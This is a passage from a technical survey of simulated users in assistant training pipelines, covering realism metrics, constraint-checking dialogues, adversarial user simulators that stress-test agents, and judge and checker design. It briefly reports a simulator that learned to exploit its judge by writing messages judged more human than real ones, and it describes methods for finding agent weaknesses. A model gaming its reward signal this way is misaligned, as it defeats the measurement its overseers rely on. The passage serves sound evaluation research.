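Suh and colleagues sorted WildBench's checklist items by the quality each one tests, to see what the assistants had learned. Training with the fine-tuned user helped most with neutrality and cultural sensitivity, specific detail, and clarity. It did not significantly change adherence to length and format requirements, such as keeping every tweet between 250 and 280 characters. People in the writing study often called the assistant trained this way natural and attentive to context, but it tended to lose when the request called for brevity or a strict format.

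A more realistic simulated user produced no measurable improvement on word limits and required formats, which are the kind of constraints that system prompts set. This may be the paper's most important result for a pipeline built on constraints.

The reward probably explains this. The judges gave one general score for helpfulness and did not mark individual rules, so an assistant that exceeded a word limit could still score well if it wrote well. In Huang and colleagues' pipeline, by contrast, constraint labels determine which reply the model learns to prefer, and the simulated user only supplies the situations. It is still unknown whether a realistic user would help there, but there is little reason to think realism could make up for poor labels.

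### How far simulated customers are from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent looks things up and changes bookings or orders. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks, with three people for each task. They then ran 31 simulated customers through the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

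They summarize the comparison in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{1}{6}\Big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\Big)$$

- $D_1$ covers communication style, such as politeness and message length.
- $D_2$ covers how much information the customer gives and how early.
- $D_3$ covers questions, hedging and pushback.
- $D_4$ covers signs of frustration, accusations and changes of plan.
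- ECE, the expected calibration error, compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and with real customers. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the difference in success rate at each level, and average the differences, weighted by the number of tasks.
- Eval measures how closely the simulated customers' ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

Each of the four behaviour scores is an average over several simple measurements. If a behaviour has the value $M$ for the simulated customer and $H$ for people, its score is

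$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

For example, 15.3% of people's messages contained a politeness marker like "please" or "thanks", compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29% of people's messages but only 1% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 7.

The best simulated customer, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Comparing the three groups of human participants with one another gave a score of 92.7, so that is the realistic ceiling.

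Most of the differences make the agent's task easier. Simulated customers tend to give all the relevant details at once, in full sentences. In one shopping task, a person returning an air purifier answered a request for a name and postcode with just the name and the digits, had to identify themselves again after an authentication error, and needed eight turns to complete the return. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, needed three. When the agent pulled up the wrong flight in another task, a person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologized and suggested something else to do. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

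Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, found the same tendency outside customer service. They had simulated users attempt the tasks from 1,000 real chatbot conversations, then compared the two sets. Real users wrote about 150 words over seven messages. GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, wrote 418 over the same number, made far fewer errors, and praised the chatbot much more.

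Stronger models do not reliably play users better. GPT-4o-mini came sixth out of the 31 models on the User-Sim Index with a score of 72.1, well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 61.7 and Claude Opus 4 at 59.2. So Huang and colleagues' cheap choice was a decent one, at least by this measure. The 31 models do not include the strongest ones of late 2026, but these results give no reason to assume, without testing, that those would play users better.

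Adding instructions to the prompt didn't work well either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and get frustrated when things went wrong. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the model expressed too much uncertainty, showed no more emotion than before, and dropped from 70.9 to 64.6 on the index. This was only one prompt and one model, but it's a reason to check what else changes when you add "be impatient" to a profile.

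Much of the index relies on matching words, so "annoyed" counts as a reaction to an error wherever it appears. The people were also crowd workers playing customers from a script, and somebody who had really lost a flight would probably be less patient.

### Why UserLM did badly as a customer

UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 on the index, below most of the prompted models. This seems surprising given Suh and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on WildChat produced a much better training partner.

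The two studies measure different things and tested different models. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned their own larger model, starting from a version already trained to follow instructions. Still, the breakdown of the index suggests a more specific reason. UserLM-8B trails DeepSeek-V3.1 by 14 points, and 6 of those come from how it gives out information. Its messages contained an average of 4.8 details such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 in people's messages. It also sometimes slipped out of the user's role and introduced itself as a customer service agent. However, only two other simulators reacted to trouble more like people did.

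This is unsurprising for a model that learned to act on a one-line summary and then received a long script full of names and numbers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to weak instruction following, and Suh and colleagues anticipated a similar problem with using their own fine-tuned user model on τ-bench.

Two other studies support this explanation. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, which uses ordinary chatbot conversations and short task descriptions, UserLM was closer to real users than all six prompted versions on five of seven measures, though some of the test conversations came from WildChat, which gave UserLM an advantage. *Intent Speaks Louder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests obedience directly by telling simulated users what kind of move to make next, such as correcting the assistant or supplying a missing detail. UserLM made the right kind of move 44.9% of the time, only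 slightly more often than when it wasn't told (36.7%), while GPT-4o followed the instruction 77.3% of the time.

A simulated user in a constraint pipeline has to follow instructions as well as sound like Marco, because it has to trigger conditional rules like the one about allergies, preferably not in every message. In this respect, its job is closer to the user's role in τ-bench than to free conversation.

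### Users who go missing

All of these scores are averages, so they can hide groups of customers who behave differently from the rest. A simulator whose customers are all mildly irritable could get the same frustration score as one where most are calm and a few are furious.

The human participants in the comparison were also a narrow group. All of Zhou and colleagues' participants lived in the United States, and 89% had English as their main language. Zhou and colleagues point to a parallel study, *Lost in Simulation* (2026), in which Seshadri and colleagues examined demographic disparities on τ-bench's shopping tasks and concluded that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for human ones. The training data for fine-tuned users is similarly narrow. UserLM and Suh and colleagues' version both learned only from English conversations with users of one public chatbot site. Naous and colleagues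 note that non-native speakers often phrase requests differently and suggest training separate models for particular groups.

How well a model simulates users also depends on what the users want. Liu and colleagues inferred from each conversation what the user did and did not know. The simulated users' knowledge matched real users' fairly well for thinking up brand names and applying for jobs, but less well for general health and political topics. Even UserLM, the most realistic model overall, failed to reproduce some patterns. Its simulated job applicants didn't mention clients and colleagues, as real applicants did. Real users also expressed more sadness when writing songs and poems than when naming a brand, a difference UserLM didn't reproduce.

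Giving the model a detailed biography seems to make this worse. Liu and colleagues gave prompted models a persona suited to each task, such as someone newly diagnosed with diabetes. They compared the kinds of personal information that simulated and real users revealed, on a scale where 0 means the same pattern and 100 means no overlap. With a tailored persona, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 49.6 to 77.7 and GPT-5.2's from 58.0 to 91.5. Both models also wrote more. Models apparently find ways to mention the personal details in their profiles.

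This is a concern for Huang and colleagues' 2,500 user profiles. The profiles lead to conversations on a wide range of subjects, but a profile of an elderly farmer does not guarantee messages that an elderly farmer would write. Given this and the cheerfulness that Li and colleagues found in model-written personas, the simulated users could easily all write like GPT-4o-mini and differ mainly in their interests.

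### Newer ways to train a simulated user

Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the one message that a real user happened to send, although the same person could have sent many others. A different team, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, therefore rewarded messages that could pass for the real user's. A judge model sees the user's earlier messages and two candidates for the next one, one real and one generated, and gives a score $s$ from 1 (the real message looks more human) to 7 (the generated one does). The reward is

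$$r = \frac{\min(s,5) - 1}{6}$$

The cap at 5 is there because, in early trials, the model learned to write messages that the judge found more human than real ones. When people had to pick out the real message in a chat, they chose the one generated by the new method 57% of the time. With plain fine-tuning, the rate was already 49%, close to chance, so this test left little room for improvement. On Reddit discussions, the new method raised the rate from 41% to 50%. A rate above 50% is slightly suspicious because it suggests that some exaggeration got through despite the cap.

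Other work aims to control what the simulated user does. *Intent Speaks Louder* presents UserIDA, a simulated user that receives one of six instructions before each message: start something new, amend the request, supply information, correct the assistant, set a tone or role, or accept the answer. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on real messages labelled with these intents. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards that ranked every message with the wrong intent, however natural it sounded, below every message with the right one. The trained model followed 86.6% of its instructions. This is promising for triggering constraints, but the six categories are too broad to make the simulated user mention a specific detail, such as a nut allergy.

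The third idea is to have the simulated user rate the assistant as well. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a private note before each message, containing a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, and a verdict on whether the assistant had followed the user's instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the notes for the training data by guessing what real users had been thinking. It found open criticism in 14% of the messages and praise in about 1%, which suggests that a realistic Marco should rarely thank the assistant. Using the simulated users' ratings as the reward, they trained assistants that matched ones trained with outside judges, with less than half the compute.

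The ratings can't replace constraint labels, however. A simulated user who hasn't seen the system prompt doesn't know that the reply was supposed to contain "wise decision-maker", and could give a high rating to one that left it out. Simulated users may also be too generous. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, rating the agent as a customer would, scored it clearly higher than people did on seeming human and being worth using again.

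### Matching the simulator to the purpose

A prompted model is the sensible default for dialogues that must test particular constraints. It can read a long profile and usually follows instructions, and judging by the User-Sim Index, an inexpensive model may work as well as the most capable one. Some extra steps are needed to make its messages realistic. The developer should start the conversation with a real user's opening message where one suits the assistant's role. A short instruction about the user's manner will probably help more than extra biographical detail, provided that someone compares the output with real messages. Message length is a useful first check, since by Liu and colleagues' figures real users averaged about 21 words per message and GPT-4o-mini about 60.

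Two models could also share the work. A prompted model would decide that Marco now mentions his niece's allergy, and a fine-tuned model would put this in his words. A checker or judge model would then have to confirm that the rewritten message still mentions the allergy. Simulated users who deliberately try to make the assistant break its rules need separate instructions.

If the assistant will be trained for general helpfulness by reinforcement learning in live conversations with the simulated user, the evidence favours using a model fine-tuned on real users' messages, and the larger the better. The assistant adapts to the simulated user over thousands of conversations, so the simulated user's quirks do more damage than they would in a fixed set of dialogues. Prompted models also did poorly as users in the human test.

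A finished assistant should be tested with at least one simulated user that was not used in its training. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking of the assistants holds. If the product serves a particular group, such as patients or people writing in a second language, it is worth collecting a few hundred real messages from that group before choosing a model to imitate them.

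## Running the conversation turn by turn

With a system prompt and a user profile ready, Huang and colleagues let the two roles talk for up to five turns. GPT-4o-mini writes both sides and also judges the replies, with separate instructions for each job. A session runs like this:

1. Start with an empty history.
2. Give the simulated user its own profile, the assistant's profile with all the constraints, and the history. It writes a question that tests some of the constraints.
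3. Add the list of constraints to the end of the question and send it to the simulated system, along with the history.
4. The simulated system replies, and the judge model marks each constraint as met or not met.
5. If the reply meets at least 80% of the constraints, add the question and the reply to the history.
6. If it meets fewer, show the model its reply and the verdicts, and ask for a better version. End the session if the reply still falls short after a fixed number of attempts.
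7. Return to step 2 until the history has five turns.

Step 3 repeats the constraints because models tend to neglect the system prompt as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a study that found significant drift within eight rounds, possibly because the added text draws the model's attention away from its original instructions. A developer should probably remove the repeated constraints before training, since real users won't type them and the model has to learn to follow the system prompt without them.

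Suppose Marco asks the cooking assistant, "My niece can't have nuts, is pesto out?" The first reply suggests sunflower seeds, but it runs to 150 words and uses a bulleted list. It meets four of the six constraints, or 67%, so the model tries again. The second reply is short enough but still uses bullets. It meets five of the six, or 83%, and goes into the conversation history. SFT would then train the target model to reproduce a reply that breaks a constraint.

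Constraints that don't apply count as met, which makes the threshold even more lenient. If Marco had asked which pan to use, the rules about quantities and allergies would probably have counted as met. A reply that broke one of the other four would still have scored 83%, although it met only 75% of the rules that applied.

The paper gives two different retry limits. The main text allows up to three refinements, while the appendix describes up to five sampled replies, followed by up to five refinements of the best one. The difference affects which sessions survive. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of reaching the threshold, at least one of four attempts would succeed 76% of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed 97% of the time. Anyone reproducing the work should choose a limit and report it.

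The sessions yielded 2,440 dialogues with 11,894 turns, an average of 4.9 turns each. The target model later generates candidate replies that continue these dialogues. The earlier assistant replies always come from GPT-4o-mini and are fairly good, so the target model is not trained to recover from its own mistakes.

### What each role is allowed to see

Huang and colleagues' simulated user is given the assistant's rules and asks questions designed to make the assistant break them. If an assistant must not reveal that it is a chef, the user might ask about its job. The user's instructions limit questions to 20 words and ban overused openings like "Hey". They also prioritize reasonable questions over challenging ones, so the user needn't test every rule each time, and about one question in ten can be small talk.

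Showing the simulated user the rules is a good way to make conditional rules apply, but the user may then make the triggers too obvious. Given a rule about users who express confusion, the simulated user could easily write "I'm confused", while a real person might write "wait, what?" or just ask the same question again. A model trained on the obvious version may learn to react to a keyword and miss the other cases. Forbidding the simulated user to reuse the wording of a trigger would be a simple precaution.

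Most simulated users, like the prompted ones that Suh and colleagues describe, know only what they want. *PersonaForge* (2026) describes a more elaborate simulated user, with a persona, memories and a task that the assistant cannot see. This user reveals what it wants gradually, asks one question at a time, checks the assistant's results and corrects its mistakes. It behaves more like a customer, but it triggers a rule about allergies, for example, only if its story includes an allergy.

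The two designs can be combined. One model could read the constraints and choose facts that will make them relevant, such as a niece with a nut allergy. A second model, given the facts but not the constraints, would play Marco. It would then mention the allergy the way a person might.

What the assistant knows about the user also matters. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, had GPT-3.5 and Mixtral act out social scenes in three ways. In the first, one model knew both characters' goals and wrote the whole scene as a script. In the second, two copies of a model talked to each other, and each knew only its own character's goal. In the third, each copy also knew the other's goal and secrets.

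Characters haggling over second-hand goods reached a deal in 94% of the scripts, but in only 30% of the conversations with private goals. In another scene, two strangers had to find out whether they had a friend in common. The friend's name came up 13% of the way into the average script, compared with 39% of the way into the average conversation with private goals. When the two copies could see each other's goals, they found the friend as often as the characters in the scripts did, but still reached deals less often. So some of the agreement in the scripts seems to come from having a single author.

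The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 1,250 scripts and put it back into conversations with private goals. It closed 93% of the deals, apparently because it had learned to agree with everyone. It barely improved at finding mutual friends, because it had learned to name a likely friend straight away, which works only for a writer who has seen both lists. These models are old, but newer ones could learn the same kind of shortcut from their training data. The cooking assistant should therefore never see Marco's profile. Otherwise it might offer a substitute for pine nuts before he has mentioned his niece, and the target model would learn to guess.

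### Planning the user's messages in advance

In Huang and colleagues' loop, the simulated user makes up each message during the conversation, so nobody controls where the conversation goes. For the half of ComplexIF that programs check, Xu and colleagues have a model plan all the user's messages at the start. They use another prompt to write the constraints into the planned messages, and a program checks that every number and quoted phrase is still there.

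A planned message may not fit the conversation by the time the user sends it. For example, Marco's second message might be "Thanks for the recipe! Now make it nut-free, in at most 120 words", when the assistant has only asked how many people are coming. So before each message after the first, the simulator reads the conversation and adapts the planned message. Marco might point out that he hasn't seen a recipe yet, then ask for a nut-free one in at most 120 words. If the adapted message loses a number or a quoted phrase from the constraint, is cut off, or sounds like the assistant, the pipeline sends the planned message unchanged.

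This guarantees that the user states the rule the checker will later test, which live generation cannot do. The safeguard works less well for rules without numbers or quotations, since an adapted message could drop "don't use a bulleted list" entirely and still pass. Huang and colleagues need it less because their constraints are in the system prompt and stay the same throughout, whereas the constraints in *StateWise* (2026) change during the conversation.

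### Stacking messages that nobody wrote as a conversation

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) builds conversations from user messages that aren't written in response to the assistant's replies. GPT-4.1 is given a real request from WildChat and writes other user messages based on it, each without seeing the others. Some paraphrase the request, as if the user were unhappy with the answer and asking again. Others ask related questions, as if the user were exploring a subject. The pipeline combines these messages into a conversation with two to eight user turns, and GPT-4.1 or another model writes the assistant's replies. The original request comes last, so any existing preference pair for it remains usable.

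For comparison, the researchers also generated self-play dialogues, in which a model playing the user changed its request, asked for clarification or built on the last answer. They added both kinds of data to the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

Their benchmark places a request at the end of a conversation and compares the model's reply with a reply to the same request alone. GPT-4.1 picks the better reply. In one version the comparison reply comes from GPT-4, and in the other from the model under test. A score below 50% in the second version means the model does worse in conversation than on the request alone. IFEval, the set of single requests with checkable constraints, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, measure changes in other abilities.

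| Training data | Conversation, against GPT-4 | Single request, against GPT-4 | Conversation, against itself | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, original model | 10.0 | 23.9 | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| + 10,000 stacked | 24.1 | 25.1 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| + 10,000 stacked and self-play | 20.7 | 25.6 | 41.9 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| + 20,000 stacked and self-play | 22.2 | 24.8 | 42.7 | 75.6 | 62.7 |
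| DPO, no added conversations | 37.4 | 42.8 | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| + 10,000 stacked | 39.1 | 43.8 | 41.2 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| + 10,000 stacked and self-play | 38.7 | 44.9 | 40.9 | 83.2 | 68.1 |
| + 20,000 stacked and self-play | 43.4 | 44.7 | 44.2 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

Both kinds of added data made the model better in conversation. With SFT, 10,000 stacked conversations did slightly better than a mixture of the same size. With DPO, the two were about equal, and the larger mixture did best. None of the runs used self-play dialogues alone, so the experiment cannot show how much better stacking is than self-play. The benchmark also favours stacking a little, because its conversations consist of related requests that each make sense alone. It doesn't test messages that depend on the previous reply, such as "shorter, please".

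The drawback is that IFEval scores fell by between 4.6 and 8.5 points after SFT, though they hardly changed after DPO. Graf and colleagues suspect that SFT depends more than DPO does on the quality of the model that writes the replies, and recommend preference training or a strong teacher model. This may be only part of the explanation, since GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 32B, which wrote the SFT replies, were both far better at chat than the model being trained. The added conversations were also general chat that had not been filtered for constraints, so the model may have learned to follow constraints less closely.

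Stacking looks like a serious alternative for Huang and colleagues' type of constraint. A judge can assess each constraint from a single exchange, so the labels don't depend on whether the user reacts sensibly to the last answer. Stacking also takes little compute, because a model can write all the user messages at once, and the conversation can't drift, because the simulated user doesn't react to the replies. But a developer who wants the assistant to handle corrections and complaints needs user messages written in response to its replies.

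### Users who look for weaknesses

A simulated user with access to the rules still lacks information about which ones are hard for the assistant to follow. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) searches for them by trial and error using StressSim, a system for testing agents rather than producing training data. The simulated user is meant to be difficult but honest, and must have the same goal as the ordinary user it replaces.

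Three components write each message. A tracker splits the user's goal into smaller goals and records the state of each one. A planner decides what the user does next, including what to reveal, what tone to take and whether to make a mistake. A third component puts the plan into words. The search changes only the planner's general instructions. After some trial conversations, a model reads what happened and proposes variations, such as revealing details later or pressing harder on an unresolved point. The best instructions survive to the next round. Each conversation earns the score

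$$R = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j - \beta\,(1 - C)$$

where $m$ is the number of subtasks, $S_j$ is 1 if the agent completed subtask $j$ and 0 if not, and $C$ is 1 if the conversation was valid and 0 if not. A valid conversation requires the user to supply all the necessary information and to stay natural, consistent and focused on the goal, without stalling or repeating themselves too much. The first term can never fall below −1, and $\beta$ is 5. An invalid conversation therefore always scores worse than a valid one, however badly the agent fails.

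With 20 trial conversations per task, the search found some simulated users who made agents fail much more often. On τ-bench's shopping tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 58.8% of conversations with a standard simulated user and 38.4% with the optimized one. Kimi K2.6 dropped from 55.2% to 27.2%. But on MultiWOZ, a set of booking dialogues, a handwritten user who kept asking for services the agent didn't offer caused more failures than the optimized one. Gemini completed 94.0% of conversations with the standard user, 85.6% with the optimized one and 65.2% with the handwritten one. A developer should try a few handwritten difficult users before running a search.

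Generating training data with the search would take a lot of compute. At 20 trials each, 2,500 dialogues would require 50,000 conversations. The search would also need a different goal, because a question can't yield a preference pair if every reply to it breaks the same rule. The most useful questions are those the target model handles correctly only some of the time.

### Swapped roles, digressions and loops

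Sometimes the simulated user takes on the assistant's role. *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) studied this in conversations from CAMEL, the 2023 project that paired a user and an assistant to work on tasks. In one conversation, the simulated user, an accountant, told the assistant to enter some expenses. After a confused apology, the accountant said, "I will enter all the expenses", and the assistant asked for the next request.

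CAMEL's format made such swaps easy to find. The user was supposed to write "Instruction:" and the assistant "Solution:", so a program could look for the wrong word. It found swapped roles in 2.94% of conversations, always on the user's side. Some conversations also had an interruption, a message with neither word that was often an apology or empty praise. The swap rate was 8.22% in those conversations, and the two figures imply a rate of about 1% in the rest. When a conversation had both problems, the interruption came first 89% of the time.

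Swaps rarely happened in the first six messages, and the conversations that contained them averaged 20.1 messages, against 14.4 overall. Longer conversations have more opportunities for both swaps and interruptions, so neither figure proves that length or confusion causes the problem. These numbers come from 2023 models and are mainly of historical interest.

Newer models still swap roles, though. In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), models acted as customers and sellers in more than 2,500 conversations about cars, hotel rooms and supplies. A GPT-4o judge looked for speakers who had adopted the other side's identity or interests, and agreed with human reviewers 91% of the time on a sample of 150. The rate of swapping ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model. The judge's definition is broader than CAMEL's, which looked for a wrong word at the start of a message,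 so the higher rates don't show that swapping has become more common. Customers swapped more often than sellers. This fits *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), which describes how simulated users tend to fall back into an assistant's habits.

The researchers counted swaps only in conversations that ended in a deal, which were 93% of the total. A pipeline that checks only whether the task got done would therefore have missed all of these swaps. Explicit warnings in the prompt and the use of reasoning models each helped a little. Making the model fill in a field stating its role before every message helped much more, cutting the rate to 9% among the GPT and Claude models tested.

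Role swaps are probably fairly uncommon in Huang and colleagues' dialogues, which stop at five turns, because the average swap came between the seventh and eighth. Swaps were also rarer in medical consultations, where the speakers were not bargaining, although Llama-3.1 8B still swapped in 30% of those. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which swapped least often, tended to do it around turn three or four, so even short dialogues need a check. A judge model can classify each user message as a customer's or an assistant's. A program can flag user messages that exceed the 20-word limit or offer help.

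Digressions are harder to judge. Das and colleagues had GPT-4 examine 200 conversations in which a group of characters solved logic puzzles, and it found digressions in 66 of them. The groups got 53.0% of the puzzles right when they digressed and 72.4% when they didn't, though harder puzzles may have caused both the digressions and the wrong answers. Digressions can also be useful in training data. Blame Shifter Master has a rule about steering off-topic questions back to work, and Marco's lasagne question tests it well. Filtering out every digression would remove all the examples that teach the assistant to follow that rule.

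Long conversations between models can also get stuck. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) describes pairs of models that talked for 25 turns. Most pairs began coherently but ended up repeating each other's last sentence until the turns ran out. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) gives examples of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini each talking to itself and drifting into ever warmer agreement. Huang and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini for both roles. Their conversations are unlikely to loop because they last only five turns, with a new test question each time, but longer dialogues would need protection against loops.

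A program can catch most loops by measuring how many words each message shares with earlier ones from either speaker. It can detect mutual praise by counting thanks and compliments and comparing the rate with the rate among real users, who hardly ever praise a chatbot. These checks should run during the conversation so that the pipeline can rewrite a bad message before later messages build on it.

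### Dropped sessions and hard constraints

Ending a session when the replies are too poor keeps bad examples out of the data, but it also removes some of the hardest constraints, because the teacher model can't follow them well enough for the session to continue.

The effect depends on how many hard constraints occur together. For example, suppose a system prompt has six constraints, and the teacher model meets each hard one only 20% of the time and the others always. If each turn allows five independent attempts, with no refinements and a threshold of 80%, every session with one hard constraint completes turn five, because the threshold allows one miss. The share falls to 57% with two hard constraints and about 1% with three.

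The data would contain many prompts with one hard constraint, many replies that break that constraint, and almost no prompts with three such constraints. The replies that break the constraint are easy to overlook because they can't be detected from the number of completed sessions.

Huang and colleagues probably lost few sessions this way. If all 2,440 dialogues had run for five turns, they would have collected 12,200 turns, only 306 more than they did, so at most one dialogue in eight can have stopped early. They also started with only about 2,500 system prompts, so few sessions can have failed at the first turn. However, GPT-4o-mini judged its own replies, and a lenient judge would also have let most sessions continue.

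Xu and colleagues' eight-reply filter is stricter, because a reply with a single miss fails. About 65% of the tasks left for program checking had only one constraint, and the number of tasks per constraint type ranged from 1 to 113. They capped each type at 50 tasks and favored tasks with more constraints, which reduced the single-constraint share to 46%. This makes the distribution more even but cannot restore the tasks the filter removed. If only one task remained for a constraint type, that task was probably unusually easy.

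A good simulated user makes the problem worse. The better Marco is at finding questions that make the assistant break a constraint, the more sessions end early, and the larger the share of questions in the surviving data that the assistant handled correctly. A developer can measure this by comparing how often each constraint applied, and how often the assistant broke it, in the sessions that survived and the ones that ended early.

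The turn that ended a session is also still useful. Its reply isn't good enough for SFT, but the history before it is fine and the question has proved hard. A stronger teacher model could write a better reply for SFT. The question can also serve as a prompt for preference pairs, which need only two replies with different labels.

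## Labelling each reply constraint by constraint

Constraint labels determine which replies stay in a conversation and, later, which replies the target model learns to prefer. Take Marco's question to the cooking assistant again, "My niece can't have nuts, is pesto out?", with two new replies. This is Reply 1:

> You can still make pesto, chef. Swap the pine nuts for toasted sunflower seeds and blend:
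>
> - 30 grams of sunflower seeds
> - 50 grams of basil
> - 40 grams of Parmesan
> - 1 clove of garlic
> - 100 millilitres of olive oil
>
> Check the seed packet for a nut warning before you start.

And this is Reply 2:

> Not at all! Pesto works well without nuts, and toasted sunflower seeds are the closest match for pine nuts. Put a quarter cup in a dry pan over medium heat and shake it for three or four minutes, until the seeds smell good and start to colour. Let them cool, then blend them with two packed cups of basil leaves, a clove of garlic and a pinch of salt. Add half a cup of olive oil in a slow stream while the blender is running, then stir in two ounces of grated Parmesan by hand, because the blades can make the cheese gluey. Check the label on the seeds too, since some factories also pack nuts. Which pasta will you serve it with?

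| Constraint | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: at most 120 words | met | not met (129 words) |
| B: metric units | met | not met |
| C: addresses the user as "chef" | met | not met |
| D: offers a substitute for the allergen | met | met |
| E: no bulleted list | not met | met |
| F: ends with a question | not met | met |
| Total met | 4 | 3 |

The two replies have almost equal totals, but their labels differ on five of the six constraints. The totals also don't show that Reply 2 is better on E and F. Huang and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which both replies score 3 but one meets only A, B and C and the other only D, E and F.

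Six constraints allow 64 patterns of labels but only seven totals, and a total of 3 could come from any of 20 patterns. An overall mark out of ten would be even harder to interpret, since it would also depend on how the judge weighs a missing "chef" against a good recipe. Separate labels are also easier to correct. If the checker for F is faulty, a developer can fix and rerun it without changing the other five labels.

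### How the judge model reaches a verdict

Huang and colleagues give the judge model the user's latest message, the reply and the full list of constraints. The judge restates each constraint, explains whether the reply follows it, and then writes True or False. For constraint B and Reply 2, it might repeat "Give quantities in metric units", point out that the reply measures basil in cups and Parmesan in ounces, and write False.

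The order matters because a language model writes from left to right, so the verdict can depend on the explanation only if the explanation comes first. Otherwise, the model can only use the explanation to justify a verdict it has already given. Restating the constraint keeps its exact wording close to the explanation.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much explanations help and whether judges do better with one constraint at a time. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met constraints and on unmet ones, so guessing scores 50%.

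| Judge model | Constraints per call | Verdict only | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | whole list | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | one | 69.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | whole list | 63.4% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | one | 75.5% | 82.2% |

Explanations added 7 to 9 points, and using a separate call for each constraint added another 7 to 12. Huang and colleagues ask for explanations but judge the whole list in one call, so they probably gave up some accuracy to save money. Judging five replies to each of their 11,894 turns would take about 59,000 calls. With nine constraints per system prompt, separate calls would raise that to about 535,000. A developer who can't afford this could use separate calls only for the constraints the judge most often gets wrong.

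The judge's input also leaves out the earlier conversation. This is cheaper and fits the requirement that each constraint can be judged from a single round. But suppose Marco's next message is "OK, and for six people?" and the assistant puts the pine nuts back. The reply would pass because nothing in the judge's input mentions the niece.

### Checkers that a model writes and tests

A checker takes almost no compute to run, but somebody has to write it, and a pipeline with thousands of constraints needs many checkers. In *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024) had language models write them. (Despite the title, no model plays a user.) Their method, AutoIF, starts with a few handwritten constraints and has a model write variations on them. For each constraint, the model then writes several checkers and several test cases, which are sample replies labelled with the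 correct verdict.

Nobody knows in advance which checkers or tests are right, so AutoIF runs them against each other. It keeps each checker that runs and passes more than half of the tests, and each test that more than half of the checkers pass. It drops any constraint left without a checker or a test.

Suppose a model wrote three checkers and three tests for "Use at most 120 words":

| Checker | 50 words (should pass) | 120 words (should pass) | 129 words (should fail) | Tests right |
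|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 120 words | right | right | right | 3 of 3 |
| Fewer than 120 words | right | wrong | right | 2 of 3 |
| At most 120 characters | wrong | wrong | right | 1 of 3 |
| Checkers right | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | |

The filter removes the checker that counts characters, but it keeps the one that wrongly rejects a reply of exactly 120 words and discards the only test that exposes the mistake. Cross-checking usually catches errors that only one checker makes, but often misses errors that most of them share.

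AutoIF then has the model read each surviving checker and describe what it checks. A separate classifier compares this description with the original constraint, and AutoIF discards the constraint if the two contradict each other. "Fewer than 120 words" doesn't contradict "at most 120 words", so the faulty checker would probably survive this step too, but it would mislabel only the few replies that are exactly 120 words long. A similar error in a checker for "use exactly three examples" would mislabel many more replies.

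The filters seem to help. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on data produced by a larger Qwen model and tested it on IFEval. The share of requests it followed completely rose from 43.6% to 46.6% with all the filters, but only to 44.4% without them. When GPT-4 produced the data, the score reached 59.5%. Dong and colleagues point to GPT-4's coding ability as an explanation, but GPT-4 also wrote the replies, so better checkers can't account for the whole improvement.

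### Which constraints suit code

Code can check constraints on form, such as length, layout and required words, while constraints on meaning, such as tone, persona or sensible advice, need a judge model. But some constraints are harder to program than they look. A search for "chef" also accepts "any chef will tell you", which doesn't address Marco. A search for "ounce" wrongly rejects "an ounce of patience". A checker for F that looks only at the last character wrongly fails a reply that ends with a question followed by an emoji. A checker repeats its mistake on every affected reply, so the mistake is easy to spot in a sample, but it keeps producing wrong labels until someone checks.

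Many conditional constraints can be checked with both methods. For Blame Shifter Master's "wise decision-maker" rule, a judge model can decide whether "the guy who signs my timesheets" is a boss, and a program can then search the reply for "wise decision-maker".

### When the condition never occurred

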